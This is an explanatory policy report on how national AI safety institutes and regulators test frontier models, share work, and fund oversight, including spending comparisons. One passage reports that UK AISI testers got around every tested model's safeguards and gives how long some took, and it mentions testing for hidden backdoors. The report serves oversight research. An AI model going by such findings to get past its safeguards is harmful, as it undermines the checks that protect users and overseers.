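# Cooperation among national AI regulators and safety institutes: the case for shared resources

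## Which public bodies oversee frontier AI, and how are they connected?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Most of the firms that develop these models have their headquarters in the United States or China. Since 2023 a number of governments have created two kinds of public body to oversee this work. An AI safety institute tests advanced AI and studies its risks, usually without power to compel a company. A regulator has legal power to demand information, impose duties or penalise a company. Nine countries and the European Union have linked their institutes and offices in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Each of these bodies is small compared with the companies it deals with. The argument that they should share expertise, tests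 and information, instead of each building its own, starts from this difference in size.

### Frontier models and evaluations

Governments agreed on a description of the AI frontier in November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the word "frontier" mainly to highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The description is relative, so the set of models it covers changes as models improve.

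Under the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, officials presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached, according to a guide to the Act maintained by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. A numerical threshold is easier to enforce than a comparison with "today's" best models, but it stays the same as models improve.

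An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In a capability evaluation, testers set the model tasks and score its answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, or open-ended ones that a grader, often another language model, marks against a written rubric. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. In red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. Agentic evaluations test models that use tools and carry out long tasks. Human uplift studies compare what people can do with a model's help with what they can do with, for example, only an internet search. These categories come from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

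To evaluate a model, testers decide why they are testing and exactly what to measure, choose questions, and then set a protocol for wording the prompts, querying the model and scoring the output. The results depend heavily on what the Network calls capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities that it has but does not display under default settings. Two institutes that elicit differently can test the same model and report different abilities, and then neither can safely rely on the other's result. Contamination can also distort results, because a model may score higher on questions that were in its training data than on unseen ones. Testers therefore often keep their questions private, and each additional institute that holds a copy increases the risk of a leak.

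### Three bodies and their legal powers

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for governments to test AI models that companies already test themselves. Developers' safety research follows no common standard of quality or consistency, and only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. TIME reported that Britain and the United States both announced institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit to gain the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models.

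The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, describes itself as a research organisation within government. It has no legal power to demand anything of a company. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that "AISI is not a regulator" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November. The committee warned that, under a voluntary arrangement, a company may release a model that the institute has not seen, leave an incident unreported, or change nothing when the institute judges a model less safe than the company does. The ten gaps it lists in the British framework include the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, had made a similar point in July, when it called for a dedicated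 regulator able to compel access for testing and set conditions for public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

In practice the companies do cooperate. In a Cabinet Office press release of 12 October 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, ministers confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The phrase suggests that British access to the models depends on the consent of both the developers and the US Government.

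That may change. A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of how little scrutiny the clause was getting, wrote that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to test their models, and apply sanctions if they refused. A model's developer could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses the model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and consultation with industry are to follow, so the clause would not by itself settle what a company must hand over. It also reported a commitment to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area,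 Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which do not include Network members Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known as the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). As NIST describes them, these instructions give CAISI no power to demand a model, a document or a payment, though other US agencies may have such powers under their own laws.

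The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It gained the power to investigate and penalise their developers on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how the office's powers escalate. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can require technical documentation and any other information it needs. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists formally alerts the office to a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts to do so and can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming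 interface or other technical means. Under Article 93, the office can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph put 3 percent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Future of Life Institute, which goes through the grounds in Article 101 one by one, applies the 3 percent maximum to a company that ignores a request for information or refuses access as well. Christoph gave a lower ceiling for these two offences, 1 percent or €7.5 million, but the institute's reading seems more reliable.

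The office intends to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which officials called their first tool of choice in the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. They kept the formal powers, including fines, for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

If a company is willing, UK AISI and CAISI can see a model sooner than the EU AI Office, although only the office has the power to demand access. The institutes most want pre-deployment access, meaning permission for an outside body to test a model before its public release, and a company can grant them this whenever it likes. The AI Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market. The office may learn of a model before then, through the duty to notify, but its power to demand access seems to apply mainly at release or afterwards.

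### How the Network came about, and who is in it

At Bletchley, twenty-eight countries, including China and India, and the EU resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China or India, took this up. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, declared a "shared ambition" to build a network among key partners.

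Germany and Italy did sign, and were potential members at that stage. However, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US government confirmed in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place for the time being. The members held their founding meeting in San Francisco that November and issued the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), describing themselves as "technical organisations".

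The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same when they met in Seoul in the summer of 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France has its own seat, while Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. Brazil, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates attended the Bletchley summit but are not members.

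China and India are the largest absences from the Network. China matters because its companies develop frontier models, many of them open-weight. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so it is hard to control once released. A group of Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is a full regulator, requires security assessments of many public AI services. India's government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, planned as a hub that works with universities and other partners. India still has ties to the Network, whose members arranged to meet at the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026.

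### What the change of name altered

In December 2025 the members of what was then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The group adopted its present name there, and the UK became its coordinator, as the UK government announced on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

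Members have explained the change in different ways. British ministers cited the pace of AI development and public trust, which they see as a condition for people and businesses adopting AI. NIST wrote that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The trade press noted the removal of "safety" from the name. MLex mentioned it in a headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), and UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* compared the change with UK AISI's own move from "safety" to "security" ten months earlier.

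In 2024, the Seoul signatories planned to share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, exchange or jointly create evaluations, and share technical resources. In February 2026 the renamed Network issued a list of agreed points, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The points all concern how to run and report a test, including stating the objective, making results repeatable, estimating uncertainty, and considering different languages and cultures. None covers incident monitoring. The members also left open whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how what is being measured could lead to real-world harm.

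The Network's first guidance document, completed in the summer of 2026, is narrower still. It covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out red-teaming, agentic evaluations and the interpretation of results. The members plan to cover agents next. The Network's published agenda therefore keeps the original plan's work on measurement but no longer includes the parts closest to preventing harm. Individual institutes may still be pursuing those parts. UK AISI, for example, still describes its purpose as understanding the risks of advanced AI.

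Under either name, the Network aligns methods and advises evaluators but makes no rules. It cannot order a company to submit a model or oblige a member to act on a finding. A method can acquire legal weight only when a member with its own powers adopts it, and the EU offers the clearest opportunity for this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily to demonstrate compliance with the Act, already requires that evaluations be reproducible and that their results hold outside the test. Christoph suggested that if European enforcement produces information about models that is useful in other countries, regulators there can build on it.

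### Forms of cooperation

Public bodies can share several things, including common methods. The Seoul signatories named most of the forms of sharing below, but not the last. They are ordered roughly by how much each authority has to entrust to the others.

- Exchanging information, from published research to confidential findings about a model. This includes incident reports, which are notices to an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.
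- Agreeing on how to test and how to report the results, as the Network does.
- Sharing the means of testing: questions, datasets, software, computing power, or staff on loan.
- Running joint testing exercises, in which several institutes design, run or score an evaluation together.
- Mutual recognition, an agreement by which one authority accepts another's tests or approvals in place of its own.

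## Can one government keep up with frontier AI on its own?

The case for sharing rests on the assumption that a single government cannot keep up with frontier AI. Its safety institute could run short of specialist staff, money and computing power, access to models, or time to test a model before its release. A rich country could largely end the shortages of staff and money by increasing the institute's budget. A larger budget would help less with access and time, which depend mainly on AI companies.

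### Specialist staff and pay

Regulators struggle to recruit AI specialists because private employers pay more, according to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI research institute Mila. The companies that develop frontier models hold nearly all the expertise on them. Without experts of its own, a regulator has to rely on what those companies tell it, and they can overwhelm it with complex material or supply only the evidence that suits them. This is called information capture, and it is a form of regulatory capture, the steering of public decisions by private interests. Von Knebel cites Boeing, which lobbied for decades for the right to certify its own work. He argues that self-certification contributed to the 737 MAX disasters because critical safety faults went unnoticed.

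In the United States, federal pay rules add to the difficulty. In May 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to do its job. It assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Other internal costs would bring the total to about $350,000 per person a year. Senior researchers and team leaders would have to earn more than the ordinary scale allows, and NIST can pay them more under special pay authorities.

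Congress may also limit how many specialists CAISI can hire. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and cap its number of "critical technical experts". The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

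Governments can also borrow staff from industry through secondments. Von Knebel cites mixed evidence on movement between regulators and companies. Some studies find that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to become competent and independent. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. A compulsory gap between the two jobs would reduce this risk but could put off applicants the regulator needs. Seconded staff take their knowledge with them when they leave, so secondments may make a regulator more dependent on industry unless it builds its own expertise.

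### What a fully equipped American institute would cost

IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year as a limited centre and $84 million as a fully equipped one. It based these figures on the staff, computing and other costs of the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary had given CAISI. It also spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI.

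The equipped centre would have four areas of work. The staff numbers below are rough estimates, calculated by dividing IFP's costs by $350,000 a person and assuming that all the costs are for staff.

| Area of work | Annual cost | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
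| Distributing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

The other $32 million supports these teams. IFP added leaders, operations and support staff, at about one for every six to ten technical staff, plus 10 percent of salaries for overhead. It then added 10 percent of the resulting staff bill for contracts and grants, and 8 percent for computing power. Applied to the $84 million total, these percentages imply about $71 million for staff and overhead, $7 million for contracts and grants, and $6 million for computing.

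By this estimate, people account for most of the cost of testing frontier AI, and computing for only about 7 percent. The computing figure may be too low. IFP itself points out that finding a model's highest capabilities takes experiments with different tools and set-ups, and each experiment uses computing power.

A limited centre could write baseline standards and run its core evaluations on new American and foreign models, checking for risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyber vulnerabilities and hidden backdoors. It would do little to inform intelligence gathering, could meet outside groups only twice a year, and would have limited capacity to work with international partners. An institute that is short of staff may therefore be least able to take part in the cooperation that could help it.

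Some of IFP's assumptions keep the estimate down. Companies already evaluate general capabilities well, so IFP assigns few people to that. Other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, would help build tests that require knowledge of weapons. IFP also expects a finished set of tests to go many years without major updates, which would free engineers for other work. That seems optimistic, because a test stops distinguishing between models once they can solve nearly all of it. For backdoors and resistance to attack, where the methods are still an open research problem, IFP says CAISI could use many more staff than it budgeted for.

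IFP's $84 million total is a reasoned estimate of roughly how much CAISI needs. IFP was arguing for more money, and the total depends on how many of the Action Plan's tasks one expects CAISI to do. Obernolte, who also wanted a larger budget, told the House committee that "it is not possible right now to know exactly how much money" CAISI requires.

### What Congress has provided

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, by IFP's count. Congress appropriated up to $10 million. The rest was half of a $10 million loan for 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology.

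Several higher figures are in circulation, but they measure different things:

- $55 million is the minimum that Congress set for all of NIST's AI research and measurement in 2026. As Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, reported, the "up to $10 million" for CAISI appears in the same instruction.
- $173 million is the administration's 2027 request for all of NIST's measurement and standards work on critical and emerging technologies. It includes $27 million for CAISI.
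- $20 million a year is what the House Science Committee's bill would authorise for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress must still appropriate the money.
- $100 million a year is the level that Obernolte proposed in place of the $20 million, which he called "insufficient". He withdrew this amendment too.

The $27 million request consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The total is close to IFP's figure for a limited centre. Officials prepared the request before the model releases of spring 2026, and Congress had not settled it by early December.

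In May the House Appropriations Committee took up a bill that would cut funding for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by $160 million to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on 12 November. With negotiations still under way, a temporary law funded the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws generally continue the previous year's funding, but the loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so CAISI may have started the 2027 fiscal year with less than $15 million.

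The administration could raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70 percent is flexible, according to IFP. The increase would take about 9 percent of that flexible money. This suggests that CAISI's budget is small more because of priorities within government than because of a lack of funds, although a cut to NIST would make reallocating the money harder.

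IFP also recommends a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropists could support CAISI's fellowships and partnerships. This would bring in money and talent, but also some of the dependence that von Knebel warns about. He points out that drug companies' fees pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's reviewing. Approvals have become faster as a result, and more drugs have later been withdrawn for safety reasons.

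### Access before release

CAISI and UK AISI get early access to closed models through voluntary agreements with the developers. NIST announced the first American agreements in August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI would give CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks.

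Under a voluntary agreement, the developer largely decides what testers see and for how long. It can withhold a model that it uses only internally. It can also provide only the version it intends to sell, with all its safeguards, which makes it hard for testers to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are blocking it. The developer also does not have to disclose its training data, which testers may need to check whether the data included their test questions.

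Evaluators also benefit from seeing a model's working notes, called its chain of thought. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of these notes to learn whether a model solved a problem by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question was flawed. A tester who receives only final answers can count the correct ones but cannot easily check this.

According to IFP, companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret because of competition, and the few briefings policymakers receive tend to be "high-level and sanitized". With more staff, CAISI could ask better questions, but it could not oblige companies to answer them.

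Open-weight models are a partial exception, because an institute can test them for as long as it likes. But it usually gets them at the same time as everyone else, too late to stop the release.

### Time to respond, and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Even with full access, an institute may have too little time before release to explore what a model can do. It can build tests in advance, but it still has to find the set-up in which each new model performs best.

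Governments also need time to act on a result. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was markedly better at hacking than earlier ones. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could use the model to secure their software (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, June 2026).

According to IFP, the US government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching this level. The White House hastily set up an interagency task force. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still did not have access to the model.

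Epoch AI's review helps explain the surprise. It found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A government that had followed the trend closely would have expected such a model later, so its plans would have needed several months of margin.

It is less clear that a larger CAISI would have prevented the confusion. With $84 million it could have monitored the trend more closely and briefed other agencies earlier. It would also have had the staff to help set up a proposed centre where banks, utilities and other operators would report AI-enabled attacks so that others could fix the same weakness. But the cybersecurity agency's problem was that it did not have the model. To solve that, Anthropic and the government would have had to agree in advance which agencies should receive a dangerous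 model first, and this would have cost little.

The episode is evidence about one government, and the account comes from an organisation that was using it to argue for a larger budget. Still, the sequence of events suggests that the time available for defence can be very short. The budget process is much slower. Officials wrote a funding request before the release, and Congress had still not decided on it more than seven months after the release.

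### What a well-funded institute can do

Britain provides the best evidence that a single government can do serious work on frontier models. In 2025 UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. That is close to the cost of IFP's fully equipped American centre and about six times what CAISI had.

The institute's budget is growing. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, published on 24 October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put this at $161 million. The announcement gives no annual figure, but if spread over three years, for example, the money would add £40 million a year.

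IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. This seems high, because US federal spending is roughly four times total British public spending, so the equivalent would be nearer $350 million on the 2025 figures. IFP may have used a narrower measure of the British budget. By either estimate, the United States spends far less on its institute than Britain does, relative to its size.

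Britain's spending has produced results. UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together its research on more than 30 frontier systems. The institute's experts had got around the safeguards of every system they tested, but this was becoming much harder for some models. Breaking the protections against biological misuse took them about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Because several companies give the institute access, it can compare models and follow trends across the industry, which a single developer cannot easily do.

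This is strong evidence that governments can understand frontier AI. A public body with good pay, enough staff and the companies' cooperation can find weaknesses that the developers missed. But this doesn't show that Britain can manage alone, because most of the models that UK AISI tests come from American companies, whose cooperation is voluntary.

British ministers are also relying on developers for other resources. In the same October package, they announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from UK AISI, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the government's contribution. The credits will help the lab do more, but they may make it harder for the lab to change suppliers or criticise them.

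### Other governments

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than either institute, but needs staff to use them. The European Commission counted more than 125 people in the office in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists, and their work is not limited to frontier model safety. The office can appoint outside experts, which eases the shortage, but it still needs staff who can judge their work.

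Smaller institutes have much less. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Singapore made its institute out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government had founded in 2022 with S$50 million. Each sum is worth less than half of what IFP would have CAISI spend in a single year. Neither country could plausibly evaluate every important model for every serious risk on such a budget, so each has to specialise or rely on work done elsewhere.

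A wider comparison appeared in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Their team used public information up to 31 August 2026 to score each country on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions:

- laws, public bodies and the resources to run them
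- safety research and the ability to test models
- checks on whether companies keep their safety commitments
- spotting new risks and responding to incidents
- rules on who is responsible for what, including for agents, open models and supply chains
- cooperation with other countries and the sharing of knowledge

Countries did best on laws and public bodies. About two-thirds had what the team called relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws and for coordination between agencies. They did worse on practical testing and control. Nearly half had such arrangements for safety research, but fewer than 40 percent had them for red-teaming and safety audits. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and only about a fifth for controlling deployment, such as by limiting a system's permissions or suspending it.

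Income explains part of the difference. The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones. These last two groups were similarly prepared overall, although the poorest countries were particularly weak in safety research and testing. Qiao and colleagues link progress in safety research and red-teaming to specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment, which a country cannot create simply by passing a law.

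The scores are a rough guide to what governments can do. Many of the underlying checks cover whether a law, standard or website exists, and a country can have all of these without being able to test a model well. The assessment also counts the actions of companies and researchers, so a country may score for red-teaming results that its companies publish about their own models, even if its government has tested nothing. The team chose countries partly because public information about them was available, and warned against reading the results as a ranking or applying them to other countries.

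Even so, the assessment suggests that most governments have found it easier to join international bodies than to exchange information through them. More than half of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation methods, but fewer than 30 percent had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

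## How large is the gap between spending on AI capability and on AI safety?

Far more money is spent on AI capability, meaning building and running more powerful AI, than on AI safety, meaning finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI. Governments, charities and AI companies all fund safety work. Published ratios of capability to safety spending range from about 100 to 1 up to 1,200 to 1, while comparisons of research spending alone give ratios nearer 10 or 20 to 1. The ratio depends mainly on whether an estimate counts data centres that serve customers as capability spending, and on how much of the safety work inside companies it includes.

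### Capability spending in 2025 and 2026

The largest figures cover the whole AI economy. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) cites a forecast that world spending on AI would grow from $1.75 trillion in 2025 to $2.52 trillion in 2026. Their later article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), puts infrastructure at $1.36 trillion, or about 54 percent of the 2026 total. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years.

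The companies best known for frontier models get less than half of this infrastructure. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power ("compute") at the end of 2025. These companies also use much of their compute to answer customers' requests (inference) rather than to develop new models.

Epoch AI separated the two uses at three companies. It took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from the documents for their January 2026 share listings. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, so they are less certain.

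| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Research took about 60 percent of compute spending at Anthropic, 79 percent at MiniMax and 95 percent at Z.ai. Anthropic's own accounts support the Anthropic figure. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a sale of shares, on 26 October. Gan (2026) used the filing in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal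 use and free users.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to figures that Gan took from the filing. If at least 73 percent of the later amount went to something other than serving paying customers, that is at least about $4.1 billion in three months, as much as Epoch AI's estimate of research compute for the whole of 2025. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

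OpenAI is larger, but its accounts became public through a journalist rather than a filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

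### Safety spending, and what companies leave out

The most useful figure from inside a company also comes from Anthropic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes a breakdown of the company's compute. Safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

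The estimate covers one week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not normally track it by type of work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company also warned that the share does not measure its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

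Six percent of Epoch AI's figure for 2025 would be about $250 million a year. At the mid-2026 rate of spending, it would be roughly $1 billion a year, or somewhat less if free users and internal work take much of the compute. These amounts exclude the salaries of safety researchers, which Anthropic has not published. The published accounts of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai do not separate safety from other research either.

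Even a company that wanted to report its total safety spending would have to decide what to include. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, counts three kinds of work as safety research: making models pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. A company could also include filters that block harmful requests, protection against theft of its models, or work to stop a chatbot giving wrong answers. These measures all reduce some risk and are also part of selling a reliable product.

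EA Crux Project's *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling*, part of an online wiki, gives a rough figure of $500 million a year for philanthropic funding for AI safety. The British and American institutes have about $104 million a year between them. Adding Anthropic's compute at its mid-2026 rate brings the total to about $1.6 billion. This total leaves out every other developer, most governments and nearly all company salaries.

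Governments also pay for safety research through ordinary science grants. Robustness (keeping a system reliable under unusual or hostile conditions) received about 6 percent of the US National Science Foundation's AI funding a year, and interpretability and fairness received about 2 percent each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*. The share for privacy-preserving methods rose from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. Much of this work is not specific to frontier models.

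The US government spends far more buying AI than checking it. Denford and colleagues counted 1,743 federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 that mentioned AI, under which agencies had committed $7.2 billion. That is about $2.8 billion a year, or nearly 190 times CAISI's budget. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, with 98.9 percent of that from the Defense Department. Some of this money may pay for testing, but the contract data do not list that spending separately.

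### How the ratio changes with the definition

The figures above give very different ratios, depending on what goes on each side.

| Comparison | Capability side | Safety side | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI infrastructure against the incomplete safety total, 2026 | $1.36 trillion | $1.6 billion | 850 to 1 |
| Anthropic's non-customer compute, at its mid-2026 rate, against the British and American institutes | $16 billion | $104 million | 155 to 1 |
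| Anthropic's research compute against the same two institutes, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $104 million | 40 to 1 |
| Other research against safety research at Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 94% of research compute | 6% of research compute | 16 to 1 |
| Other AI research against robustness, interpretability and fairness, US National Science Foundation | 90% of grants | 10% of grants | 9 to 1 |

The ratio of 850 to 1 includes all data centre spending as capability spending. If frontier companies use only a quarter of the infrastructure and devote 60 percent of that to research, capability spending falls to about $200 billion and the ratio to about 130 to 1. These shares are crude assumptions, but applying them removes most of the apparent gap without changing the figure for safety spending.

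The often-quoted ratio of 100 to 1 comes from a similar calculation. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and capability investment at more than $100 billion. It gives a ratio of 100–150 to 1, but those figures work out to 80–143 to 1. The wiki's page on philanthropy puts industry spending in 2025 at more than $300 billion, which would give 240–430 to 1 with the same safety estimate. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* quotes 200–1,200 to 1 and acknowledges that the ratio depends on how one counts.

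These figures are all estimates. The safety figure is especially weak, since Anthropic's safety compute alone may now cost as much as the wiki's estimate of worldwide safety spending. Anyone who quotes the 100 to 1 ratio should say which spending it covers and in which year.

The comparison between a company's research spending and the institutes' budgets is the most relevant to the argument about public oversight, and it is also changing the fastest. Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled in a year, while the institutes' budgets grew much more slowly. If Britain spreads its additional £120 million over three years, the mid-2026 ratio falls from 155:1 to about 100:1, but one more doubling of Anthropic's spending would push it back above 155:1.

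### Counting researchers and papers

Headcounts avoid some of these problems. In the March 2026 opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson gave what she called a rough estimate that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. If that is about right, UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is a substantial part of the field, although its budget is tiny compared with a frontier company's.

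Publication counts are an imperfect measure of spending on AI safety. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had a language model classify each by its title. A reader pointed out that the count missed many Anthropic safety posts that appear only on a separate website. Finke suggested using preprints instead and weighting them by the number of authors. Even then, companies choose what to publish, and they have more reason to keep capability research secret than safety research. A high share of safety papers could therefore accompany a low share of spending on safety.

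### Does the gap prove that safety needs more money?

A company could take safety very seriously and still spend many times more on capability, because training a frontier model requires enormous amounts of hardware, while much safety work depends mainly on skilled people. The Institute for Progress, for example, allotted only about 7 percent of its proposed budget for CAISI to computing.

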